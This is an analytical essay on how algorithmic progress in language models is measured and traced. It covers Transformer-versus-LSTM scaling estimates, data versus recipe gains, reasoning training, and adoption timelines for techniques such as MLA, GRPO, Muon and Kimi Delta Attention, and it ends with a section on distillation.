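The LSTM runs stopped at roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curve to about 100,000 times that compute, where a small error in the exponents greatly changes the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to their results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent advances still made up most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the total.

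The total also differs between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes an early version's figure of 21,400x for 2017 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930x for 2012 to 2023 in their ICML 2026 conference abstract and 3,360x for the same period in the latest version. Anyone quoting a total should give the version and the end year.

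Poor tuning could also bias the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. The models also have a context length of only 128 tokens, far shorter than that of commercial models, and the value of a component such as rotary encoding probably depends on context length.

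Other work supports a large advantage for the Transformer, though not the exact curve. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation results in the original 2017 Transformer paper, from runs of around 10^19 FLOP, to estimate a gain of 20x to 50x. They also trained small language models and found that changes they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smallest models worse and had little net effect as the models grew. A laboratory that tested only small models would have rejected those changes.

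Gains can also shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found the same pattern for data in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which compared raw web text with five filtered versions. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, because large models could learn something even from poor pages. Mohri and colleagues predict that a raw collection of 240 trillion tokens could beat a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is far beyond any current training run, so filtering still makes sense today.

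Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2x, taken from earlier papers. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute. These estimates differ too much to establish the size of the gain, but 2x is probably too low for a large model.

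### The choice of baseline can create or remove progress

When an advance's gain grows with scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts model every year, using more compute each time but never changing the recipe.

Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to show algorithmic progress of about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain is 2x in the first year and 2x in every later year, so progress is zero. (This uses the constant 2x for mixture-of-experts models. If that gain also grows with scale, the second rate would be above zero.)

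Both answers are valid. The first shows how much worse off the developer would be with a 2012 design, and the second shows whether the developer's methods are better than the best ordinary alternative. The second is usually more useful for forecasting, because developers aren't considering a return to LSTMs. A fast rate of progress against an old baseline doesn't mean that today's models would improve if compute stopped growing.

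A yearly rate should therefore come with a named baseline and a compute budget for each year. In Forethought's reading of the early version of the paper, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did historically, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed compute still came from the switch to Transformers.

### Better data or better models

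Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) attributes the best argument for this view to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of material written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure, and compares the model to a pupil whose parents have drilled them for one exam since birth.

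Millidge also cited the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each made around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He said he was arguing from experience, and suggested settling the question by training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained a model on every combination of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and trained some combinations at five compute levels up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss depends on the data, they compared the models by their average score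 on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0x gain, while six years of improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7x gain. This result supports Millidge, at least for small models.

The two gains do not multiply, however. Their product is 44x, but when Patel and Han changed both the data and the recipe, they measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Their error range of 1.49x to 1.65x a year compounds to 11x to 20x over the same period, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If both single gains are measured from the 2019 data and recipe, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about another 1.25x from the 2025 recipe.

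Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute gains can still fail to multiply, because converting a score into compute depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, which differs between combinations. Patel and Han trained each combination in the full grid only once, so some of the remaining 12% is noise. 15x is the appropriate figure for tracking compute-equivalent gains.

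The result could look quite different for large models. Patel and Han note that small models benefit most from clean data because they have little capacity for anything else, which agrees with Mohri and colleagues' findings. Many architectural advances matter mainly because they stop large training runs from failing, and that benefit can't be seen in a small run. Datasets of English web prose also had an advantage on the benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with simple English questions.

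Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate and did not test machine-written data, which developers now use widely. Their joint rate of 1.57x a year is well below the 3x usually quoted for pretraining, so either much of the progress appears only at larger scale or the experiment left out important advances.

Epoch AI thinks that data and scale dependence both matter but that neither fully explains the pace of progress. It notes that models improved a great deal in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is a good reason not to rely on scale alone. Better data explains that improvement more easily than advances that need larger training runs do.

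### Reasoning training

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers make such models by training them further on worked examples of reasoning and with reinforcement learning.

The estimate of a roughly 10x gain from this training comes from Ho and Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), which used published scores. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI probably started from. The reasoning training itself most likely added less than 20% to the compute.

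Anthropic's models gave a similar result. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The training and letting the model think for longer each contributed a factor of roughly 3.

This makes reasoning training one of the largest single advances anyone has measured, but the 10x figure does not apply to every task. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics competition test as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed no improvement. Gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because good answers are harder to reward automatically or because developers have worked less on those skills.

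Post-training advances like this are harder to measure than pretraining ones for several reasons.

**Thinking time changes the result.** With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text for each answer. A higher token limit raises the score, and so the apparent gain, even when the training is the same. Any report of a gain should therefore include the token limit used.

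**Outsiders rarely know which model a developer started from.** Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. OpenAI's o3 may have started from GPT-4o or from the newer GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's models are even harder to separate, because DeepSeek trained its base model V3 partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model R1.

**A controlled experiment is difficult.** Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. The tiny models that researchers use for architecture tests may therefore show no gain. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably helps more at larger scale, but found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. The result also depends on all the earlier stages of training, so the experiment has to hold many more things fixed.

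**The equivalent pretraining run may be impossible.** For a large gain, it might need more text than exists. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and treats reinforcement learning as a change that efficiency figures can't really capture. That seems too strict for tests on which older models also improved with more compute, but it is reasonable for tasks that no amount of ordinary pretraining would let a model complete.

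For tracking, it is safer to record post-training gains separately for each benchmark, along with the thinking time allowed, than to multiply them into a pretraining estimate.

### Checking a developer's claim

Developers often announce efficiency gains with little detail. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said that the company's new closed model could match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A tracker should ask for the following before relying on such a claim.

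1. **The baseline.** A gain over a developer's own previous model may partly reflect that model's weaknesses. A comparison with a strong public recipe is more useful.
2. **The compute levels.** The developer should give the largest run it actually trained with each method, the level at which the gain applies and whose budget it held fixed. An estimate far beyond the largest run needs a range.
3. **The tuning.** *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, asks researchers to report the settings they tried, the number of trials and whether every method got the same tuning budget. Without this, a gain below 2x could easily come from a poorly tuned baseline.
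4. **The measure.** The claim should name the test data or benchmark, and the comparison should use finished training runs. If the developer fitted curves, it should also give the loss it assumed no model could get below.
5. **All the compute.** The count should include post-training, any teacher model and the generation of training data. It should also give the compute used per answer.
6. **The parts.** If several things changed, the developer should measure the joint gain directly and test data separately from model design.
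7. **A second measurement.** Another team should be able to repeat the comparison. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* includes new measurements of two rival designs, 1.35x for one and 1.30x for the other. That is useful evidence, though its developers had some interest in their rivals doing poorly.

Meta meets only part of this list. It names the baseline and says it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models, then compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It attributes the gain to nine months of changes to architecture, optimisation and data curation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test or tell how much of the gain came from data.

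The claim is still plausible, because Muse Spark came out about a year after Llama 4 Maverick and a tenfold gain in a year matches Anson Ho's best guess for the field. A tracker could record it as Meta's own estimate, extrapolated from small models, of a gain of at least 10x for a whole recipe. The tracker couldn't use that estimate to assign a gain to any single technique.

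## Tracing a technique from its first appearance to open-weight models

Public records can usually show when a technique appeared and who adopted it, even when nobody has measured its gain well. In six recent cases, a second developer released an open-weight model with the technique 4 to 13 months after its first public record. Four of the six techniques came from companies that publish their models' weights, and one came from a public programming contest. The sixth, which probably brought the largest gain, came from OpenAI.

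### Building a dated history

A useful history of a technique has four dates: its first public description, its first use in a large model, the first open-weight model that uses it, and the first such model from another developer.

1. Define the technique by its mechanism, in a sentence. Names are unreliable because developers rename things.
2. Search backwards for the earliest description, through the citations in later papers and the change history of public code. Use the first version of each paper, since developers revise papers after release.
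3. Find the first large model whose developer confirms using the technique.
4. Find the day people could download an open-weight model that has it.
5. Search forwards for other developers' models, and check that they trained them from scratch. A model that starts from someone else's weights inherits their architecture. Yandex built its October 2025 model on Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, so that model's design reflects Alibaba's choices.
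6. Write down the evidence for each date and read the date as "no later than". An earlier paper or model may always turn up.

According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page listed 27 July as the planned release date for the weights. Step 4 uses the later date.

### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
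|---|---|---|
| Paper | How the method works, and that it was public by that date | Who used it first, or whether it works at larger scale |
| Technical report | Use in a particular model | Anything the developer preferred to leave out |
| Configuration file and model code | The architecture of the released weights | The optimiser, reinforcement learning method or training data |
| Code history | When a change became public | How much the change helped |
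| Licence | What users may legally do with the weights or code | Where the technique came from |
| Citation | What the developers had read, or at least knew of | What they actually used |

Configuration files and model code are the best evidence for architecture, because the weights don't work with the wrong code. This evidence can appear before the weights do. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, described K3's mix of attention layers five days before the weights were due.

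Training methods are harder to confirm than architectural changes. An optimiser or a reinforcement learning method leaves no component in the finished model, so outsiders mostly depend on what the developer writes. MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026 without a detailed technical report. Anyone can see what kind of attention the model uses, but not which optimiser trained it.

### Multi-head latent attention

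DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its open-weight V2 model in May 2024. MLA reduces the memory needed to process long texts. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, each of many parallel "heads" computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model caches these keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts the cache takes up a lot of memory.

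Earlier methods shrank the cache by making heads share keys and values, but according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) they performed worse than ordinary attention. MLA stores one compressed vector, c, for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

- c = W₁ × h
- keys = W₂ × c
- values = W₃ × c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three W's are matrices it learns in training. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives the usual sizes as 512 numbers for c, plus 64 that encode the token's position. DeepSeek's V3 model has 128 heads, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, or 57 times fewer.

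DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93% smaller than that of its previous 67-billion-parameter model. The two models differed in other ways too, so MLA doesn't account for the whole reduction. MLA's effect on quality is less clear. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls its performance comparable to that of ordinary attention, while the review calls it better. The gain in training compute is probably small either way, and most of the benefit comes when people use the model.

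Small developers adopted MLA first. The configuration file of MiniCPM3-4B, a Chinese model from September 2024, includes a setting for the size of MLA's compressed vector. Adoption in large models took longer. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, as a scaled-up version of V3's architecture. Z.ai and Ant Group adopted MLA in GLM-5 and Ling 2.5 in February 2026, 21 months after V2. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released only two months before GLM-5, did not use it. A developer can rarely change a model's attention without training a new base model, which probably explains much of the delay.

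### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a less computationally demanding form of reinforcement learning. The standard method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score. Answers that score above the prediction become more likely in future. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

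GRPO drops the critic and compares answers with each other.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiment).
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can move.

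If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence of how GRPO compares with PPO, which uses a critic that GRPO omits.

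DeepSeek published the 7-billion-parameter model's weights and used GRPO again in V2 three months later. Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight model from September 2024, also describes training with GRPO. GRPO became more widely used after R1. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. By March 2025, SWE-RL had used GRPO to train a model to repair software, and the model solved 41% of the problems in a standard test (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025).

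### Muon

The optimiser Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to the contest's repository, *modded-nanogpt*, Keller Jordan and a collaborator introduced Muon on 4 October 2024 and cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speed-up of 1.26x. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a speed-up of 1.35x. The repository has no log for this record, unlike the two before it, so the date depends on the organisers' table.

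A search of papers alone would have missed this, because contestants publish their changes as code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists later improvements by code submission. Jordan prefers it that way, and the blogger varunneal quotes him as saying "I only trust speedruns" about new optimisers.

Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once, whereas AdamW, the usual optimiser, scales the update to each weight separately. Muon keeps a running average, M, of the changes calculated from recent batches of text. Any matrix can be written as M = U S Vᵀ, where S contains the strength of the update in each of several independent directions. A few directions usually dominate. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, which leaves U Vᵀ, so the weaker directions count about as much as the dominant ones. A short series of matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iteration,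 approximates U Vᵀ closely enough.

Moonshot adapted Muon for large models in February 2025. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot added weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights during training, and changed the size of the updates. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, now offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. Moonshot's version multiplies each update to an A × B matrix by 0.2 × √max(A, B). The entries of U Vᵀ have a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so the scaled entries have a typical size of about 0.2 whatever the matrix's dimensions, which is close to the usual size of AdamW's updates. Developers can therefore keep the learning rates they already tuned for AdamW.

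Moonshot tested this on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published the weights. In July 2025 it used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same month, and NVIDIA lists GLM-5 among the later models trained with it.

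Moonshot put Muon's gain over AdamW at about 2x. Wen and colleagues measured 1.1x to 1.4x for the best new optimisers, and found that two rivals overtook Muon once there was enough training data per parameter. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested much larger models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW, with an advantage that grew with batch size. A gain between 1.1x and 2x is plausible for a large run, and large batches are a good reason to expect more than 1.1x.

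### Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals

Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation and the cache grow as the text gets longer. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as the model processes the text. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, KDA controls separately for each value in that memory when to overwrite old information. A fixed memory can lose details, so Moonshot uses ordinary attention in one of every four layers.

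Moonshot introduced KDA with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Featherless AI's *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Base* (2025) dates the release of the weights to 30 October 2025, the day the paper appeared. It also lists the reported gains, which are a cache up to 75% smaller and output up to six times faster on very long texts. The 75% reduction follows almost directly from the design, since only one layer in four still needs a cache that grows with the text.

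KDA reached the frontier of open-weight models with K3 in July 2026. Moonshot reports on its own site that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 (Kimi, 2026). That figure combines the effects of every change, including a new mixture-of-experts design and better data, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much KDA contributed.

K3 also uses Attention Residuals. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. With Attention Residuals, a layer can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. gmt8press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) dates the technique to mid-March 2026 and reports a 1.25x gain in training efficiency on a 48-billion-parameter model.

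A second developer adopted both in November 2026, when the Russian search company Yandex released an 80-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch with KDA, Attention Residuals and Muon. The team tested changes one after another, training each configuration on 2 trillion tokens, which is unusually good evidence that it chose the techniques deliberately. With about 3 billion active parameters, each test would take roughly 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, far more than most published ablations.

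The whole project took about six months. Yandex may therefore have started from Moonshot's earlier papers, before K3 was public.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but did not publish the details of its method. DeepSeek released R1's weights 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining its own method.

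DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming, and used GRPO to reinforce correct answers. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek did this without showing the model any worked examples first. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored 79.8%.

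Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek may therefore have used a tenth as much compute, though the o1 figure could easily be off by a factor of several.

DeepSeek had a working model of this kind before January, because it used an early R1 to help train V3. The V3 report dates from December 2024, but DeepSeek revised it in February 2025, after R1 came out, so a tracker should check that the original version mentions R1. (It does.)

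R1 is the first well-documented case of an open-weight model trained this way, but there may have been an earlier one. In November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which also reasoned at length before answering. Alibaba didn't explain how it had trained the model, which could have learned to reason this way by imitating worked examples instead.

### The dates together

The figures in brackets are months since the first public record.

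| Technique | First public record | First large model | First open-weight model | First found from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (3) | DeepSeekMath 7B, Feb 2024 (0) | Qwen2.5-Math, Sept 2024 (7) |
| MLA | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (0) | DeepSeek-V2 (0) | MiniCPM3-4B, Sept 2024 (4) |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | o1-preview (0) | R1, 20 Jan 2025 (4) | R1 (4) |
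| Muon | Speed run, 4 Oct 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 (9) | Moonlight, Feb 2025 (4–5) | Moonlight (4–5) |
| KDA | Kimi Linear, 30 Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (9) | Kimi Linear (0) | Yandex's model, Nov 2026 (12–13) |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot's report, March 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (4) | Kimi K3 (4) | Yandex's model, Nov 2026 (8) |

Across the six cases in the table, techniques took a median of about six months to reach another developer's open-weight model. This median is not a forecast for the next technique, because the table can't include techniques that nobody else adopted or that a closed company still keeps secret.

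When an open-weight company invents a technique, it often releases an open-weight model that uses it at the same time. The technique then spreads to rivals, including closed developers, who can read the published papers. Open-weight developers also borrow freely from each other. Moonshot's K3, for example, combines the company's own KDA with a modified form of DeepSeek's MLA and a version of Muon.

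When a closed company invents a technique, others first have to learn that it works and then figure out how. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a cycle in which a closed company jumps ahead and others identify and reproduce its key advances. Matching the closed model's performance can take longer than adopting its technique. On their tests, open-weight models reached o1-preview's original level only in May 2025, with an updated R1 released four months after the first R1.

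### Do the largest advances come from the most compute?

Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations, such as modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. Only one of the six cases here came from such a company, but a simple count is a poor test of the claim, because the claim is about the importance of advances and a count gives a 1.25x improvement the same weight as a 10x one.

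Judged by the size of the gains, the claim holds up fairly well. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain up to 2023. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and Google's DeepMind produced Chinchilla. Reasoning training, which came from OpenAI and gave a gain of about 10x on some tests, is probably the largest measured advance since then. Muon's 2x is the largest reported training gain for a single technique from an open-weight developer or the speed run. MLA and KDA save a great deal of memory, which is a different kind of gain.

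This evidence has some bias in each direction. Closed companies no longer publish most of their methods, so public lists omit their smaller advances and make open-weight developers look more productive than they are. The Transformer's estimated gain depends on a very long extrapolation, and the case for the claim would be much weaker without it.

It is also unclear whether compute produced the ideas. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took only around 10^19 FLOP, which many groups could run today. Epoch AI accepts that inventing these techniques may not have needed much compute, though it finds it telling that rich companies still invented them. But those companies also hire more researchers and pay them better. Compute probably matters more for testing whether an idea still works in a large model, because those tests need much more of it.

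Papers from open-weight developers will therefore reveal many useful advances early, but perhaps not the most important ones. Those are more likely to appear first as an unexplained jump in a closed model's performance.

### Where the dates go wrong

**Secret earlier use** is the error that outsiders can do least about. A closed company may use a technique for months before anyone else hears of it, so the first public record can come well after the first use. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If o1-preview had waited as long, R1's weights would have come out 348 days after o1-preview finished training, not just 130 days after its release. Public release dates can also make copying look slower than it was. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic's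 first public reasoning model came out months later.

Independent discovery can look like copying. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for maths, and R1 was not simply a copy of o1. But R1 was not entirely independent either, since OpenAI's release probably persuaded DeepSeek, and many others, that the approach was worth much more effort.

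A cleaner example comes from biology, where academics built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, about seven months after DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2. They knew that AlphaFold 2 worked and what its general design was, but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. That was enough for RoseTTAFold to score about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

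**One idea can have several names.** DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. Among other changes, DAPO discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because it learns nothing from them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three as different ways of handling the spread of scores within a group. Searching only for "GRPO" would miss some adopters, and counting three separate inventions would overstate progress. All three belong to one family if the technique is defined as "score each answer against other answers to the same question, without a critic".

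This problem is harder with KDA because it refines an earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, also in three layers out of four. If the technique being traced is KDA itself, its history starts with Kimi Linear, but if it is the broader idea of replacing most attention layers with a fixed-size memory, the history starts earlier and Yandex was far from the second adopter. Either definition is reasonable, but the intervals are comparable only if the tracker uses the same one throughout.

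**Adoption doesn't prove a gain.** Developers copy successful models, sometimes whole, so a component may spread without helping much. MiniMax M2.5 used an older form of attention instead of MLA. Raschka still found it slightly ahead of GLM-5 on one popular coding test, though GLM-5, a model more than three times larger, did better across a wider set of tests.

The gain can also depend on what the developer wants to save. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and found that AdamW took less training time. In the standard version of its code, Muon's calculations took more than half of the time. The result may not apply to large models trained on many chips, but a small team with one chip could make its training slower by switching to Muon because K2 used it.

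## Establishing how open-weight developers obtained an advance

DeepSeek released R1's weights 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It could have worked out the method itself, hired someone who knew it or trained on OpenAI's outputs (distillation), and the interval doesn't show which. The route matters because companies and governments can block only some routes. A company can cut off a customer who is copying its model's answers, but nobody can withdraw a published paper. Outsiders can often prove that a developer reused another model's weights and can usually document its use of published methods, but they can rarely prove distillation, the route people argue about most.

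### What would count as evidence

| Route | Evidence that would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Own invention | The earliest public record is the developer's own, with tests of rejected versions | Secret earlier use elsewhere |
| Published work | The same mechanism appears in the code after the paper came out, and the developer cites it | A citation without use |
| Reconstruction from hints | Work starts after a rival's announcement, and the result differs in its details | Independent discovery |
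| Staff movement | A technique the old employer never published appears at the new one soon after a move | Coincidence, or general skill |
| Distillation | Account records, the training data itself, or a student that repeats its teacher's oddities | Web pages that already contain the teacher's text |
| Reuse of weights | Statistical tests on the parameters, or a declared base model | Disguised weights or a missing declaration |

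Most models use advances obtained in several ways. Kimi K3 uses Moonshot's own inventions, techniques that others published and, if US officials are right, answers from Anthropic's Claude.

Staff movement is the hardest route to document. A public profile can show when someone changed companies, but not what they told their new colleagues. Much of what they bring is a sense of which experiments are worth running, which doesn't appear in papers or weights files.

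RoseTTAFold, which nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months, is a clear case of reconstruction because DeepMind hadn't yet published its full methods. According to Epoch AI, the academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape directly from aligned sequences of related proteins, used attention, and handled rotations of the protein consistently in its final module.

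It is unclear whether the academics who built RoseTTAFold needed less compute than DeepMind needed for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. But the academics used 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, and at the 30% utilisation Epoch AI assumes, those chips could have done about 5.8 × 10^21 operations with their fast matrix units. The academics certainly avoided having to search for an approach that works.

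### How distillation works

A developer who wants to learn from a closed model can do it in four steps.

1. Collect or write many prompts that call for the desired skill, such as fixing bugs in a program.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers, with as much of its reasoning as it will show.
3. Discard bad answers. A program can check a maths result or run the code, and a model can grade the rest.
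4. Train the student to predict the stored answers, one token at a time.

For a prompt x and a stored answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the fourth step minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student model assigns to the token the teacher model generated. The loss falls as p rises.

Distillation originally referred only to training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" 60% and "therefore" 35%, the student learns both numbers instead of only the word the teacher outputs. This gives the student more information per token, but closed services rarely reveal full probabilities.

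The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at problems, and training then reinforces what the teacher prefers. This works better than stored answers alone because the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen3 report gives a score of 74.4% on the AIME mathematics competition with this kind of training, compared with 55.0% from stored answers.

### What R1 taught smaller models

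The best public results come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists the scores on AIME, on the easier competition problems in MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
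| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes 6 × N × D, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is around 0.02% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. (It leaves out the training of Qwen2.5, without which the student would have had little to build on.)

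Epoch AI describes these student models as learning from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples. That method makes the results more relevant to closed models, since any customer can collect a closed model's written answers.

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. It kept 47% on GPQA, but this overstates how much it retained, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing gives 25%. The student kept only 19% of R1's margin over guessing.

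The difference probably has several causes. MATH tests a fairly small set of standard procedures and is close to saturated. AIME problems need longer chains of reasoning, in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. GPQA requires scientific facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. The active-parameter column hides this difference in capacity, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the largest student.

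Epoch AI finds that distillation improved performance on GPQA as much as a several-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, and on MATH as much as an increase of several orders of magnitude. Anyone who looked only at the MATH result would conclude that distillation can close almost any gap.

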